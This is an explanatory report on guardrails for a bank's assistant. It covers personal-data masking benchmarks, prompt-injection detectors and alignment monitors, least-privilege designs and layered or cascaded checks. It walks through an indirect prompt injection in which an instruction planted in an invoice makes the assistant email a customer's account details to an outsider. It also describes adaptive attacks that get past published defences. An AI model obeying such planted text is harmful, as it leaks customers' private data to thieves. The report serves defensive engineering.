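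Cisco's detector had an advantage because its training labels followed the same definitions as the new test labels. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels, and still in 9 under the original ones. It has only 141 million parameters and took a median of 20 milliseconds per text, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter. On three kinds of identifier, its recall was about 65% in Hindi and Telugu but between 96.9% and 100% in the six European languages.

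### Typos, missing punctuation and tidy résumés

Customers' chat messages are usually messier than the texts in a test set. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared three tools on 100 tidy English texts and 560 messy ones, with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mixture of languages. The tools were spaCy, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general language model instructed to list personal data. F1 scores were only moderately lower on the messy texts, falling from 0.755 to 0.691 for spaCy, from 0.818 to 0.762 for Presidio and from 0.921 to 0.848 for Qwen.

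Recall for individual types of data varied much more:

| | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Places | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Card numbers | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| US social security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |

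Qwen's results for card numbers look worse than Presidio's, but its errors may do less damage. Qwen often found the card number but labeled it a social security number, so an application that masks both would still have hidden it. Presidio missed card numbers with unusual spacing, and those would have stayed in the log. Likewise, many of the place names counted as missed by Qwen were inside longer text it had marked as an address. Some of the other missed places were invented towns such as Kellieborough, so recall on real towns may be higher.

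Unlike the other two tools, Qwen sometimes produced output too malformed for Zafar and Nowaczyk's program to read. This happened on 14 of the 560 messy texts, and every item in those texts counted as missed. A bank that uses a language model for masking should hold back any text for which this happens instead of logging it unmasked.

Presidio looks far better in a test by the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared four designs on 100 synthetic résumés with 900 pieces of personal data and 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, that had to stay:

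| Design | Median time | Personal data caught | Business terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 0.20 ms | 88.9% | 100% |
| Presidio, with added patterns | 37.59 ms | 100% | 100% |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 30.23 ms | 100% | 100% |
| spaCy for names, patterns for the rest | 13.48 ms | 100% | 100% |

All four designs also searched each résumé for its owner's name, which the system already had. The 100 items the patterns missed were all names of referees, which the system did not have. Adding a model to find them took little time compared with the main model, which took a median of 9,120 milliseconds to answer. The bank has the name of every logged-in customer, so it can also search for that name and mask it without a detector.

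The perfect scores mainly show that the task was easy. All the résumés had the same layout and drew on ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. The team also wrote its own patterns for addresses and dates of birth. On REDACT, which covers 25 languages and 51 types of data, Presidio's F1 was 0.195.

The perfect record on business terms also depended on a stop-list, a hand-made list of words that the tool must not treat as names. Without it, the designs that use a model would have masked the "jack" in "pallet jack". But the stop-list could also leave real names unmasked, which the test did not measure, because the tool discards any detected name that contains a listed word. If the bank listed "Victoria" to protect the name of a savings account, the tool would not mask the name of a customer's sister Victoria.

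### Which detector for which data

No tool is best for every type of data, but the tests support some choices:

| Data | Reasonable choice | Evidence and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity numbers with a fixed format | Patterns | Presidio found every US social security number, even in messy text |
| Card numbers | Patterns plus a trained detector | Presidio missed 30% in messy text; Cisco's detector found 97.6% in its own test |
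| Email addresses | Almost any tool | Recall was usually above 93%, but patterns miss "john at gmail dot com" |
| Phone numbers | A trained detector or language model | Presidio missed about a quarter in messy text, often because of extensions |
| Names | The known customer's name, plus an entity model | spaCy found 95.1% in messy text; stop-lists can expose real names |
| Street addresses | A language model | Qwen found 98.1% in messy text; towns on their own are difficult for every tool |
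| Health, religion and similar details | A large general model | Recall was 74% to 77%, in synthetic text |

Using GPT-4.1 or Claude for the last row would mean sending unmasked text to another company, which is often what the bank wants to avoid. If the bank has the hardware, it could run a large open-weight model instead. On the 48 documents where Brynjólfsson and colleagues compared models with people, Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 0.80, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.4, 0.77 for the participants' pooled choices and 0.64 for Privacy Filter.

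### Count missed items and needless masks separately

F1 weights missed items and needless masks equally, so a tool can score higher than another while leaking more. Zaratiana and colleagues tested their own GLiNER2-PII and four other tools on 100 legal and 100 medical texts from SPY, a public test set. GLiNER2-PII had the highest average F1, at 0.471, compared with 0.373 for Privacy Filter.

The results for legal texts show what F1 can hide. If a collection of such texts contained 1,000 sensitive items, the measured rates would produce these counts:

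| | F1 | Items found | Items missed | Needless masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2-PII | 0.475 | 722 | 278 | 1,318 |
| Older multilingual GLiNER model for personal data | 0.388 | 308 | 692 | 282 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.360 | 640 | 360 | 1,920 |

The older GLiNER model has a higher F1 than Privacy Filter but misses almost twice as many items. Privacy Filter makes nearly seven times as many needless masks. A bank that wants to protect its logs would still prefer Privacy Filter, but a bank whose fraud team needs readable text might not.

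Both kinds of error look more frequent in this test than they would be in use. The test requires exact boundaries, so a mask that is one character too long counts as both a missed item and a needless mask. Hsu and Berlin point out that SPY labels only data about the writer of the text. Masking the phone number of the writer's landlord therefore counts as needless, though a bank would probably want it masked.

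In its own test, the bank should count an item as missed only if someone could still read it after masking, regardless of the label the detector gave it. It should list missed items by type, because one visible card number matters more than ten visible towns. To measure needless masking, it can follow Yashwant and colleagues in choosing beforehand which words must stay visible, such as fee names, amounts and the names of its accounts. It can then set a limit on missed items for each type of data and choose the tool that keeps the most of these words while staying within those limits.

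## Planted instructions and the theft of data through agents

Masking keeps Maria's card number out of the log, but it does not stop the assistant from sending her data to a thief. Suppose she uploads the outsider's invoice, which contains a planted instruction to email him her account details, and asks what the invoice is for. The assistant looks up her balance and emails it to him, using only the access that the bank gave it.

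*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which a third party turns the system against its own user, from a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's developer, usually to get harmful content. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, prompt injection is possible because the application joins other people's text and the user's text into one input, so the model can treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction. *NetInjectBench* (2026) calls a prompt injection *indirect* when the instruction is in a document, a web page or a tool's output.

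A guard model has little to flag here. Maria's question is harmless, and so is an email that begins "Here are the account details you asked for", which would be correct if it went to Maria. Access control blocks the assistant from other customers' files but lets it read hers, because it is working for her. Such thefts have been possible in real products. EchoLeak, an attack that the SingGuard team at the Chinese company Ant Group cites, used a single crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot silently send out sensitive documents.

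### What LlamaFirewall inspects

Meta's framework has three parts, which inspect different things: incoming text, the agent's behaviour and any code that it writes.

*Prompt Guard 2* is a small classifier, with 86 million or 22 million parameters, that labels incoming text from users and tools as "benign" or "malicious". It doesn't need a written policy. The first version was designed to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it produced too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore narrowed the new version to explicit attack wording, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions.

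In Meta's private English test, the larger version detected 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. The smaller version detected 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds per text, compared with the larger version's 92, but it is weaker in languages other than English.

The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the bank has to cut a longer document into pieces. A 3,000-token contract makes six. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance for the whole contract is

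1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%

The bank should therefore set the cut-off on whole documents of the kind its customers upload.

AlignmentCheck examines the agent's actions rather than the invoice. After each step, a larger language model checks whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request, given the agent's earlier steps and its reasoning for the action. In one example from *LlamaFirewall*, a user asks an agent to visit two named websites and send feedback to their owners. The agent opens the first site and then one the user never mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flags the second visit. The two checks took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds.

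At the bank, emailing a stranger has nothing to do with explaining an invoice, so AlignmentCheck has a good chance of catching the theft. A subtler version would be harder to catch. If Maria asks the assistant to email a summary to her accountant, and the planted sentence only supplies a different address, the action still looks like the one she requested. Meta's standard prompt includes the line "When in doubt, assume the action is not misaligned" and an instruction to pass actions that are related to the request.

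AlignmentCheck does not receive the tools' raw output, so it is harder for the planted sentence to manipulate the checker too. The agent may still repeat that sentence in its reasoning, and Meta lists this kind of manipulation as a remaining risk. The check needs a capable model. With Llama 4 Maverick, it caught over 83% of hijacked agents in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless runs. Much smaller models raised far more false alarms.

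*CodeShield* uses static analysis to check model-written code, searching it for known weaknesses without running it. It would not detect the email to the outsider, but it could help if the bank also uses a model to write software and the model copies an unsafe database query from a website. Such a query could let an attacker read the bank's records, even though nobody planted an instruction. On a hand-labelled set of generated code, 96% of CodeShield's flags were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure examples. Meta says a quick scan of about 60 milliseconds is enough for around 90% of cases in its own use, and a slower scan handles the rest.

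### Meta's results on agent tasks

Meta tested the two injection defences on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in which agents use tools, with attacks planted in the tools' output. It took recorded runs by ten language models, with and without attacks, and ran the checks over the recordings:

| | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6% | 47.7% |
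| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama 4 Maverick) | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, with almost no loss of useful work. Adding AlignmentCheck raises that to about nine in ten, but together the two checks also interrupt about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. Most of that loss comes from AlignmentCheck. A bank might accept the loss when an agent sends emails or makes payments, but not every time it answers a question about a fee.

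The test used recordings rather than live agents, so its figures may not match real use. A live agent might recover after a blocked step, which would reduce the loss of useful work. The protection could also be weaker, because Meta counted an attack as stopped if a check flagged the recording at any point, even after an email had carried the stolen data out. All the attacks were of one type, which Meta calls narrow, and it expects Prompt Guard 2 alone to leave gaps against more varied attacks.

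### A newer guard for agents

In July 2026, the SingGuard team presented SingGuard-NSFA, the framework that divides threats between requests and responses. It comes in four sizes, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Ant Group's *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF* lists it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its fast mode returns a separate score for each group of threats. A slower mode writes out its reasoning first, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, so it suits investigations better than live chat.

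All the scores below are the developers' own. On the two test sets they built, the largest model's F1 was 97.0% for requests and 98.3% for responses, compared with 84.8% and 91.3% for the best rivals. The team concedes that it also wrote the list of threats and the training data, which may inflate these results.

A third test set, adapted from five public collections, is more informative. It has 2,315 risky and 1,120 harmless items. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how many harmless items each guard flagged:

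| | Risky items found | Harmless items flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA 9B | 97.6% | 33% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, another guard for agents | 99.5% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.0% | 51% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 24.9% | 3% |

SingGuard-NSFA has the best F1 of the four, at 91.3%, but flags a third of the harmless items. Those items come from the same collections of attacks, so a bank's everyday messages would presumably trigger fewer flags. Prompt Guard 2's result is far below the 97.5% in Meta's test, which measures something different. The test here includes requests, with no explicit attack wording, to steal information or misuse tools, and most of its items are not in English.

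The test also removes the source of each instruction, which matters a great deal in a real injection. The SingGuard team took each planted instruction out of its document and presented it as an ordinary request. An instruction to send a file to an address may be legitimate from a user but an attack from an invoice, and a guard that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish the two.

The bank would have to adapt the tool to its own case. The framework relies mainly on its check on requests, with its check on responses as a backstop for attacks that arrive through tools. But the response check defines leaks as exposed passwords and keys, and an email containing Maria's balance includes neither. The bank could run the invoice through the request check, or train an additional small classifier on its own examples, which the design allows without retraining the main model. Extra classifiers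 take little compute to run, but they can raise more false alarms. When the team added its own to Llama Guard 3, recall on requests rose from 52.5% to 94.1%, while precision fell from 95% to about 78%.

### Filters at the tool boundary, and doubts about the tests

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried something simpler than a trained detector. They placed an ordinary language model, with a short instruction, on either side of each tool:

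- The *Minimizer* reads what the agent is about to send to a tool and removes private data that the user's task does not require. It might delete Maria's balance from an email about the invoice.
- The *Sanitizer* reads what comes back from a tool and rewrites it without any suspicious instructions. The agent would receive the invoice's items and amounts but not the outsider's sentence.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, they measured these results:

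| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| AgentDojo's injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack, and adding the Minimizer only removed more data that the agent needed. The detector halved the number of completed tasks, a far larger drop than Prompt Guard 2 caused in Meta's recordings, so the number of tasks lost to detection depends heavily on the detector and its cut-off.

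A perfect score from such a simple filter made the team suspicious of the tests, and they found several faults. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the planted instruction. Some scoring rules count a finished task as a failure because the agent sent an extra message. After the team corrected such faults, an undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

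Agent Security Bench, another public test, had a worse problem because it forced the attacker's tools on the agent and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attacks' success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A third test, InjecAgent, does not measure useful work, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues mainly object that the attacks are too weak. Many use fixed phrases or conspicuous formatting that a language model can easily spot. On one part of AgentDojo, they strengthened the attacks in stages, eventually adapting them to the defence, and the Sanitizer's failure rate rose from zero to 30%. PromptArmor, a rival filter, failed in 75.5% of cases.

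Tests can also make a defence look less disruptive than it would be in real use. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses longer, changing tasks in which some documents contain instructions that the agent should follow. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on earlier tests performed poorly on it. A filter that removes every instruction would also remove legitimate ones, such as an invoice's request that the payer quote a reference number.

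### Attackers who adjust to the defence

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues found that such attacks got past all twelve defences they examined, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. They still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because detectors block unsophisticated attempts.

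Computer security has long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works and has time to try again, and Nasr and colleagues want defences for language models tested to the same standard. The assumption is realistic for open tools, which an attacker can download and study for as long as they like. Meta's recorded attacks and fixed test sets such as the SingGuard team's cannot meet this standard, because the attacks in them never change.

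If none of 300 fixed attacks succeeds, the bank can be about 95% confident that the success rate for similar attacks is below 1%. That figure does not apply to an attack that somebody writes next month after reading how the filter works. A better test is to give people the full details of the set-up and a few weeks to try to get a dummy account's data out. Even if they fail, the bank learns only that these people did not manage it in the time they had.

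### Limiting what the assistant can do

Some planted instructions will get past any detector, so the bank also has to decide how much damage a missed one can do. If ordinary code fills in the address on every email the assistant sends, using only the one in the customer's file, a sentence planted in an invoice may still fool the assistant, but it can't redirect the email to the outsider.

Security engineers call this principle *least privilege*, which means that a program gets only the permissions its current task requires. The bank cannot leave this to the model's judgment. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models in two set-ups, with 500 attacks per model in each. The attacks made the agents misuse their permissions in 90.6% of cases on average when the agents decided step by step, and in 79.1% when they planned first. The more capable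 models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they are better at following complicated instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the principle into a rule of thumb. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
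- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The bank's assistant has all three properties, since it reads invoices, looks up accounts and sends email. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. The bank could use a separate session without account access to read the invoice, or it could let the assistant email only the customer. If a task requires all three, Meta recommends supervision, such as having a person approve each action.

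Agents can also leak data through web requests. In an example from *LlamaFirewall*, an AI travel agent leaks a user's chat history this way, so a bank that restricts email but lets the assistant open any web address could still lose data. The rule also covers only the worst outcomes. Even if the assistant can write only to Maria, a planted sentence could still lead it to give her a false explanation of the invoice.

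Finer rules can depend on where data comes from and where it is going. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present SEAGENT in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It tracks how information moves between an agent and its tools and blocks actions that break the developer's rules. They report few false alarms and little delay. The bank could apply the same idea to its masking and restore real account numbers only in text that goes to Maria. An email to anyone else would then contain the stand-ins, which are useless to a thief.

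CaMeL, a research system, goes furthest in this direction. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works, which for Maria's summary would be roughly as follows:

1. One model reads only Maria's request and writes a plan: read the invoice, summarise it, send the summary to her accountant.
2. Another model reads the invoice. It has no tools, so it can return text but cannot act.
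3. A program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before the email leaves, the program checks the recipient against the bank's rules. An address that came from the invoice fails the check.

The planted sentence can still distort the summary, but it can neither add a step to the plan nor redirect the email.

### What the limits cost

Restrictions reduce the useful work an agent completes, just as detectors do. In the AgentDojo tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, a filter that limits which tools the agent may use cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 6.8%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.0% to 73.1%. The Sanitizer caused a similar drop in completed tasks. The remaining attacks presumably used tools that the task itself required, and against these, limiting who the agent may email works better than limiting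 whether it may send email.

CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero, but the agent completed only 53.6% of tasks. It also used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and on two groups of tasks it took about two and a half times as long as the simple filters. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not reproduce all of CaMeL's results and used published figures for the rest, so the comparison is rough. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance more favorably, as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

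Some of the loss may come from incomplete tool descriptions. CaMeL has to write its plan before it sees any tool's output, so it needs a description of the output's form in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the standard tool descriptions in two test sets lacked this information, and that CaMeL was not reasonably useful without it. Adding it takes a developer modest effort, once for each set of tools. Writing the rules takes longer, because somebody at the bank has to decide which data may go where.

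For a bank assistant, though, the strictest limit may be among the least inconvenient, because most customers who want something by email want it sent to themselves. Maria cannot have the assistant write to her accountant unless the bank lets her add his address on a separate page and confirm it with her password. The assistant can then use that address but cannot add another.

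## Combining several checks in one application

The bank now has a guard model, a masking tool, a detector for planted instructions and a rule about email addresses, and it needs a program to run them in the right order and act on the results. The bank could connect each tool as a separate service, but *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes the drawbacks. Every service adds delay, and a failed check leads to another attempt or a manual review. Different teams also write slightly different rules for the same thing, such as what counts as a leak of personal data, and then have to make each correction in several places.

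A framework that combines checks keeps their order, the responses to a flag and the logging settings in one configuration. The right response depends on what a check finds. The application should block a request for a scam letter, but it only needs to mask a card number that a customer pasted into a question. It can remove a planted sentence from an invoice. An employee can decide cases that the policy leaves open, if there aren't thousands a day. The log shows which check blocked a customer's request and why.

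### NeMo Guardrails and the course of a conversation

NVIDIA's free framework NeMo Guardrails sits between the application and the model, documents and tools that it uses. It calls its checks "rails". According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, they run in this order:

1. Input rails allow, change or reject the customer's message.
2. Retrieval rails filter or change documents before the model receives them.
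3. Dialog rails guide the conversation and choose the next step.
4. Execution rails check what goes into a tool and what comes out.
5. Output rails allow, edit or block the answer.

Most of these rails can run the kinds of detector described earlier, but dialog rails work differently. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Colang, a small language in which developers write example messages and the steps that should follow them. Suppose a bank customer asks whether to move her savings into the Growth Fund. The framework finds the most similar examples and has a language model summarise her message in a short phrase, such as "ask for investment advice". If the bank has written a rule for that phrase, the rule sets the next step, perhaps "explain both products without recommending one", and the model writes a reply to match. If there is no such rule, the model chooses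 the next step.

This rule tells the assistant how to respond to a question that breaks the policy, whereas a guard could only report the violation. But if the model summarises the question as "ask about fees", the rule never runs. Rebedea and colleagues tested the method on 231 banking messages covering 77 kinds of request. The method needed at least three examples of each kind to work well, and some models varied their wording so much that the framework had to accept similar phrases as a match.

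Rebedea and colleagues also tested input and output checks that use a language model to vet each text. GPT-3.5 blocked 93% of harmful requests without the checks and close to 99% with them. With the checks, it also blocked 2% of helpful requests. At that rate, the bank's application would block 1,990 of its 99,500 harmless messages a day. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to use the framework alongside a model's own refusal training, not as a replacement for it.

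If the bank starts from NVIDIA's suggested layout, it has to add its detector for planted instructions to the retrieval and execution rails, because NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists jailbreak protection only under input rails.

### OpenGuardrails and any-guardrail

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses one guard model to detect both harmful content and attempts to manipulate the assistant, and a separate, smaller pipeline to find and mask sensitive data. Each request to the guard can set its own categories and cut-off, so the bank could apply stricter settings to emails than to on-screen replies without running a second model. Wang and Li report that 95% of checks finish within 274.6 milliseconds.

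Wang and Li argue that a large language model understands subtle manipulation better than a small classifier such as Prompt Guard 2. Their published scores come mainly from tests of harmful content, so they are weak evidence of how well the model detects planted instructions. Because one model does both jobs, a weakness in it can affect both, and Wang and Li concede that it may be open to targeted attacks.

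The bank should also check what the sensitivity settings do. The paper says high sensitivity should flag less certain cases, but it sets the cut-off at 0.3 for "low" and 0.7 for "high". Since the guard flags anything at or above the cut-off, a message that scores 0.4 would be flagged at "low" and pass at "high". If the bank chose "high" for its emails, it could end up with the most permissive setting.

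Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail has a narrower purpose. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that guard models are tedious to compare because they take input and express verdicts in different ways. The library handles those differences, so a developer can switch guards by changing a name and any settings the new guard needs. It does not arrange the checks into a pipeline or decide what to do with a flag. It is most useful when the bank is choosing a guard, though a cut-off chosen for one guard won't suit another.

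### How errors add up

Suppose that the application stops a message when any one of three checks flags it, and that each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless messages that it stops is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

At the bank, that is about 5,850 harmless messages flagged a day, compared with 1,990 for a single check. If all three checks flagged the same messages, the share would stay at 2%.

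Overlapping errors, by contrast, raise the combined miss rate. If two checks miss 20% and 30% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). But if the second check also misses everything that the first one misses, the combined miss rate is still 20%. The bank then pays for a second check that catches nothing new and may add false alarms.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks on the same text. With miss rates m₁ and m₂,

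joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is zero when the misses are independent. For miss rates of 20% and 30%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.76, because the second check must miss some messages that the first one catches.

| Overlap between the misses | Missed by both | Of the bank's 500 harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance (ρ = 0) | 6% | 30 |
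| Moderate (ρ = 0.4) | 13.3% | 67 |
| Complete (ρ ≈ 0.76) | 20% | 100 |

The bank can run both checks on the 200 harmful examples it collected for testing its guard and count how many both miss. If one check misses 40 and the other misses 60, both should miss about 12 of the same examples by chance. If both miss 35, the second check catches only 5 of the 40 that the first one missed.

Even these calculations can be too optimistic about a complete pipeline. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak refusals, and adapted their attacks to the defences. Without safeguards, 74% of the attacks succeeded. A guard model alone reduced that to 3%, and all seven safeguards together to 2%, a difference too small for the test to resolve. (The guard was less impressive against a second type of attack, which succeeded in 19% of cases.)

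On 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, adding the other safeguards to the guard raised the share the model failed to answer from 26% to 83%. That is higher than both the 60% that at least one safeguard had refused on its own and the 81% expected if the safeguards' errors were independent.

The prediction failed because two of the safeguards change the main model's input, which led to refusals that none of the seven safeguards had caused alone. These percentages do not apply directly to the bank, which uses different tools. But masking also changes the text that later checks read, so the bank has to test the assembled pipeline as well as its parts.

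### Why two guards make the same mistakes

Two guards trained on similar data share the same gaps. If neither was trained on requests about hiding "haircuts" in asset valuations, both will probably let such a request through. If their shared examples label most questions about card fraud as harmful, both may block a question from a worried victim. Using guards from different companies doesn't solve this if both companies used the same public datasets or had the same large model label their examples.

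Shared training data is only one reason safeguards fail on the same requests. Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards had no training data in common, yet their failures still tended to overlap. Much of the overlap came from the requests themselves, because the main model complied with some far more readily than with others.

Language models also share errors in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so two better guards may have a larger share of their errors in common than the two they replace.

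A second check therefore helps most when it relies on different evidence. *Agentic Security* (2026) suggests a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the attacker cannot fake. The bank's email rule is an example of such a fixed rule, because the wording of an invoice cannot change the address on file.

### Sending only doubtful messages to the slow guard

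The bank can have a fast guard read every message and pass some to a slower guard, which judges them against the full policy, so the fast guard need not block messages by itself. OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall in this way to choose which texts go to Safety Reasoner in areas such as biology and self-harm. Ponak and colleagues introduce a guide that covers when to use such a cascade, how to set its cut-offs and when a single model is the better choice.

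Suppose the fast guard passes on 5% of the bank's 100,000 daily messages, including 450 of the 500 harmful ones. The slow guard then flags 90% of the harmful messages it receives and 10% of the harmless ones (all invented figures):

| | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast guard alone | 450 | 4,550 | 9% |
| Fast guard, then slow guard | 405 | 455 | 47% |

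The cascade removes nine in ten of the false alarms but misses 45 more harmful messages. If the slow guard repeated all the fast guard's false alarms, the cascade would remove none of them. To choose its cut-offs, the bank needs to test the slow guard on messages the fast guard has flagged, since these are harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

The cost per message is

c + bs

where c is the cost of a fast check, s the cost of a slow one and b the share passed on. Suppose a fast check takes 15 milliseconds of computing time, about as long as HiveTraceLab's small guard, and a slow one takes 3.6 seconds, like the fastest version of SingGuard-NSFA's reasoning mode:

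| | Computing time per day, one message at a time |
|---|---|
| Fast guard on everything | 25 minutes |
| Fast guard on everything, slow guard on 5% | 5 hours 25 minutes |
| Slow guard on everything | 100 hours |

The cascade takes about an eighteenth of the computing time needed to run the slow guard on every message. The slow guard reads only one message in twenty but still accounts for more than 90% of the cascade's computing time. *Escalate or Close* (2026) points out that when any system passes 5% of its traffic to a slow stage, that stage uses more computing time in total than the fast stage if one slow check needs more than 20 times the computing time of a fast one. The bank would therefore save more computing time by passing on fewer messages than by finding a faster first guard.

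The average delay also falls, but a message that goes through both stages takes longer than if it had gone straight to the slow one. In *CT0* (2026), a test of models for security work, two-stage checks for phishing took 65 milliseconds on average, compared with 635 for the slow model alone, because the first stage sent only 7 of 1,000 cases to the slow model. For code review, it sent 89 of 251, and the average fell only from 616 to 335 milliseconds.

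The main risk is that the slow guard never checks what the fast guard lets through. *Escalate or Close* tested this on web attacks, using a fast first stage that passed the most suspicious 20% of traffic to a stronger model. The stronger model alone caught 99% of one type of attack that was absent from the training data, but the cascade caught only 19% when its first stage was a simple model of short text sequences. A better first stage raised this to 79%, and a set of rules trained on no attack data raised it to 97%. On recent attacks, however, the cascade with those rules caught only 73%, while the stronger model alone caught 98%.

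Another design sends only texts that score near the cut-off to the slow stage and lets the fast guard decide the rest. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows why the width of this band matters. With a cut-off of 0.15, a band from 0.10 to 0.20 selects borderline texts, while one from 0 to 0.30 can send most of the traffic to the slow stage. This design saves money on obvious violations, but it leaves the fast guard's confident mistakes uncorrected, so the bank should check how often they occur.

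The first stage can need even less computing if it reuses the main model's work. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state while the model processes a text. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens traffic with such a probe and sends what it flags to a stronger combination of checks. Anthropic estimates the extra computing at roughly 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. A bank that runs an open-weight model could also train a probe, because it has access to the model's internal state, but it would need to test the probe against attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one probe caught 89% of plainly harmful prompts but none of the prompts that their main attack had rewritten.

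### Checking an answer that the customer is already reading

Customers dislike waiting for a complete answer, so frameworks can check the answer in pieces. By default, NeMo Guardrails checks 200 tokens at a time and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous piece for context. A 640-token answer needs four checks, which process 790 tokens in total.

But with the default setting, the customer receives each piece before the check runs, as NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains. If the check then finds another customer's account number, the application can stop the rest of the answer, but it can't mask or rewrite the piece already shown on the screen. The answer breaks off with an error message, which the bank's application should turn into something a customer can understand.

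The alternative setting holds each piece until it passes the check. This prevents the leak, but the customer must wait for the first 200 tokens to be generated and checked. Smaller pieces shorten the wait but require more checks and give each check less context. Neither setting helps much when an answer's harm is clear only from the whole text.

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* measured an average wait for the first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, over 20 requests to GPT-4o. The 0.55-second figure comes from the default setting, which shows text before checking it, so the bank cannot use it to estimate how long customers would wait for checked pieces. By default, OpenAI's own guardrails library instead completes every check before showing any output, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

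The bank could show general explanations of its products immediately and hold any answer that draws on account data until the checks finish.

### The bank's full pipeline

The checks now fit together like this:

| Stage | Check | Response to a flag | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Login | Ordinary code limits searches to the customer's own files | Refuse access | A customer asks for someone else's statement |
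| 2. Incoming message | Patterns, a trained detector and a search for the customer's name | Replace the data with stand-ins | Maria's card number ends up in the log |
| 3. Every request | Fast guard with a low cut-off | Pass it to stage 4 | A request for a scam letter |
| 4. Suspicious requests | Slow guard that reads the bank's policy | Block it, limit the answer or ask an employee | The fast guard would have blocked a fraud victim |
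| 5. Documents and tool results | Masking, then a detector for planted instructions | Remove the passage or withhold the document | The outsider's sentence in the invoice |
| 6. Tool requests | Code checks the card's owner and the email address, and a language model compares the action with the customer's request | Refuse the action | A planted sentence that stage 5 missed |
| 7. Answers and emails | Guard that reads the request and the answer together | Replace or hold the text | A harmless question that leads to investment advice |
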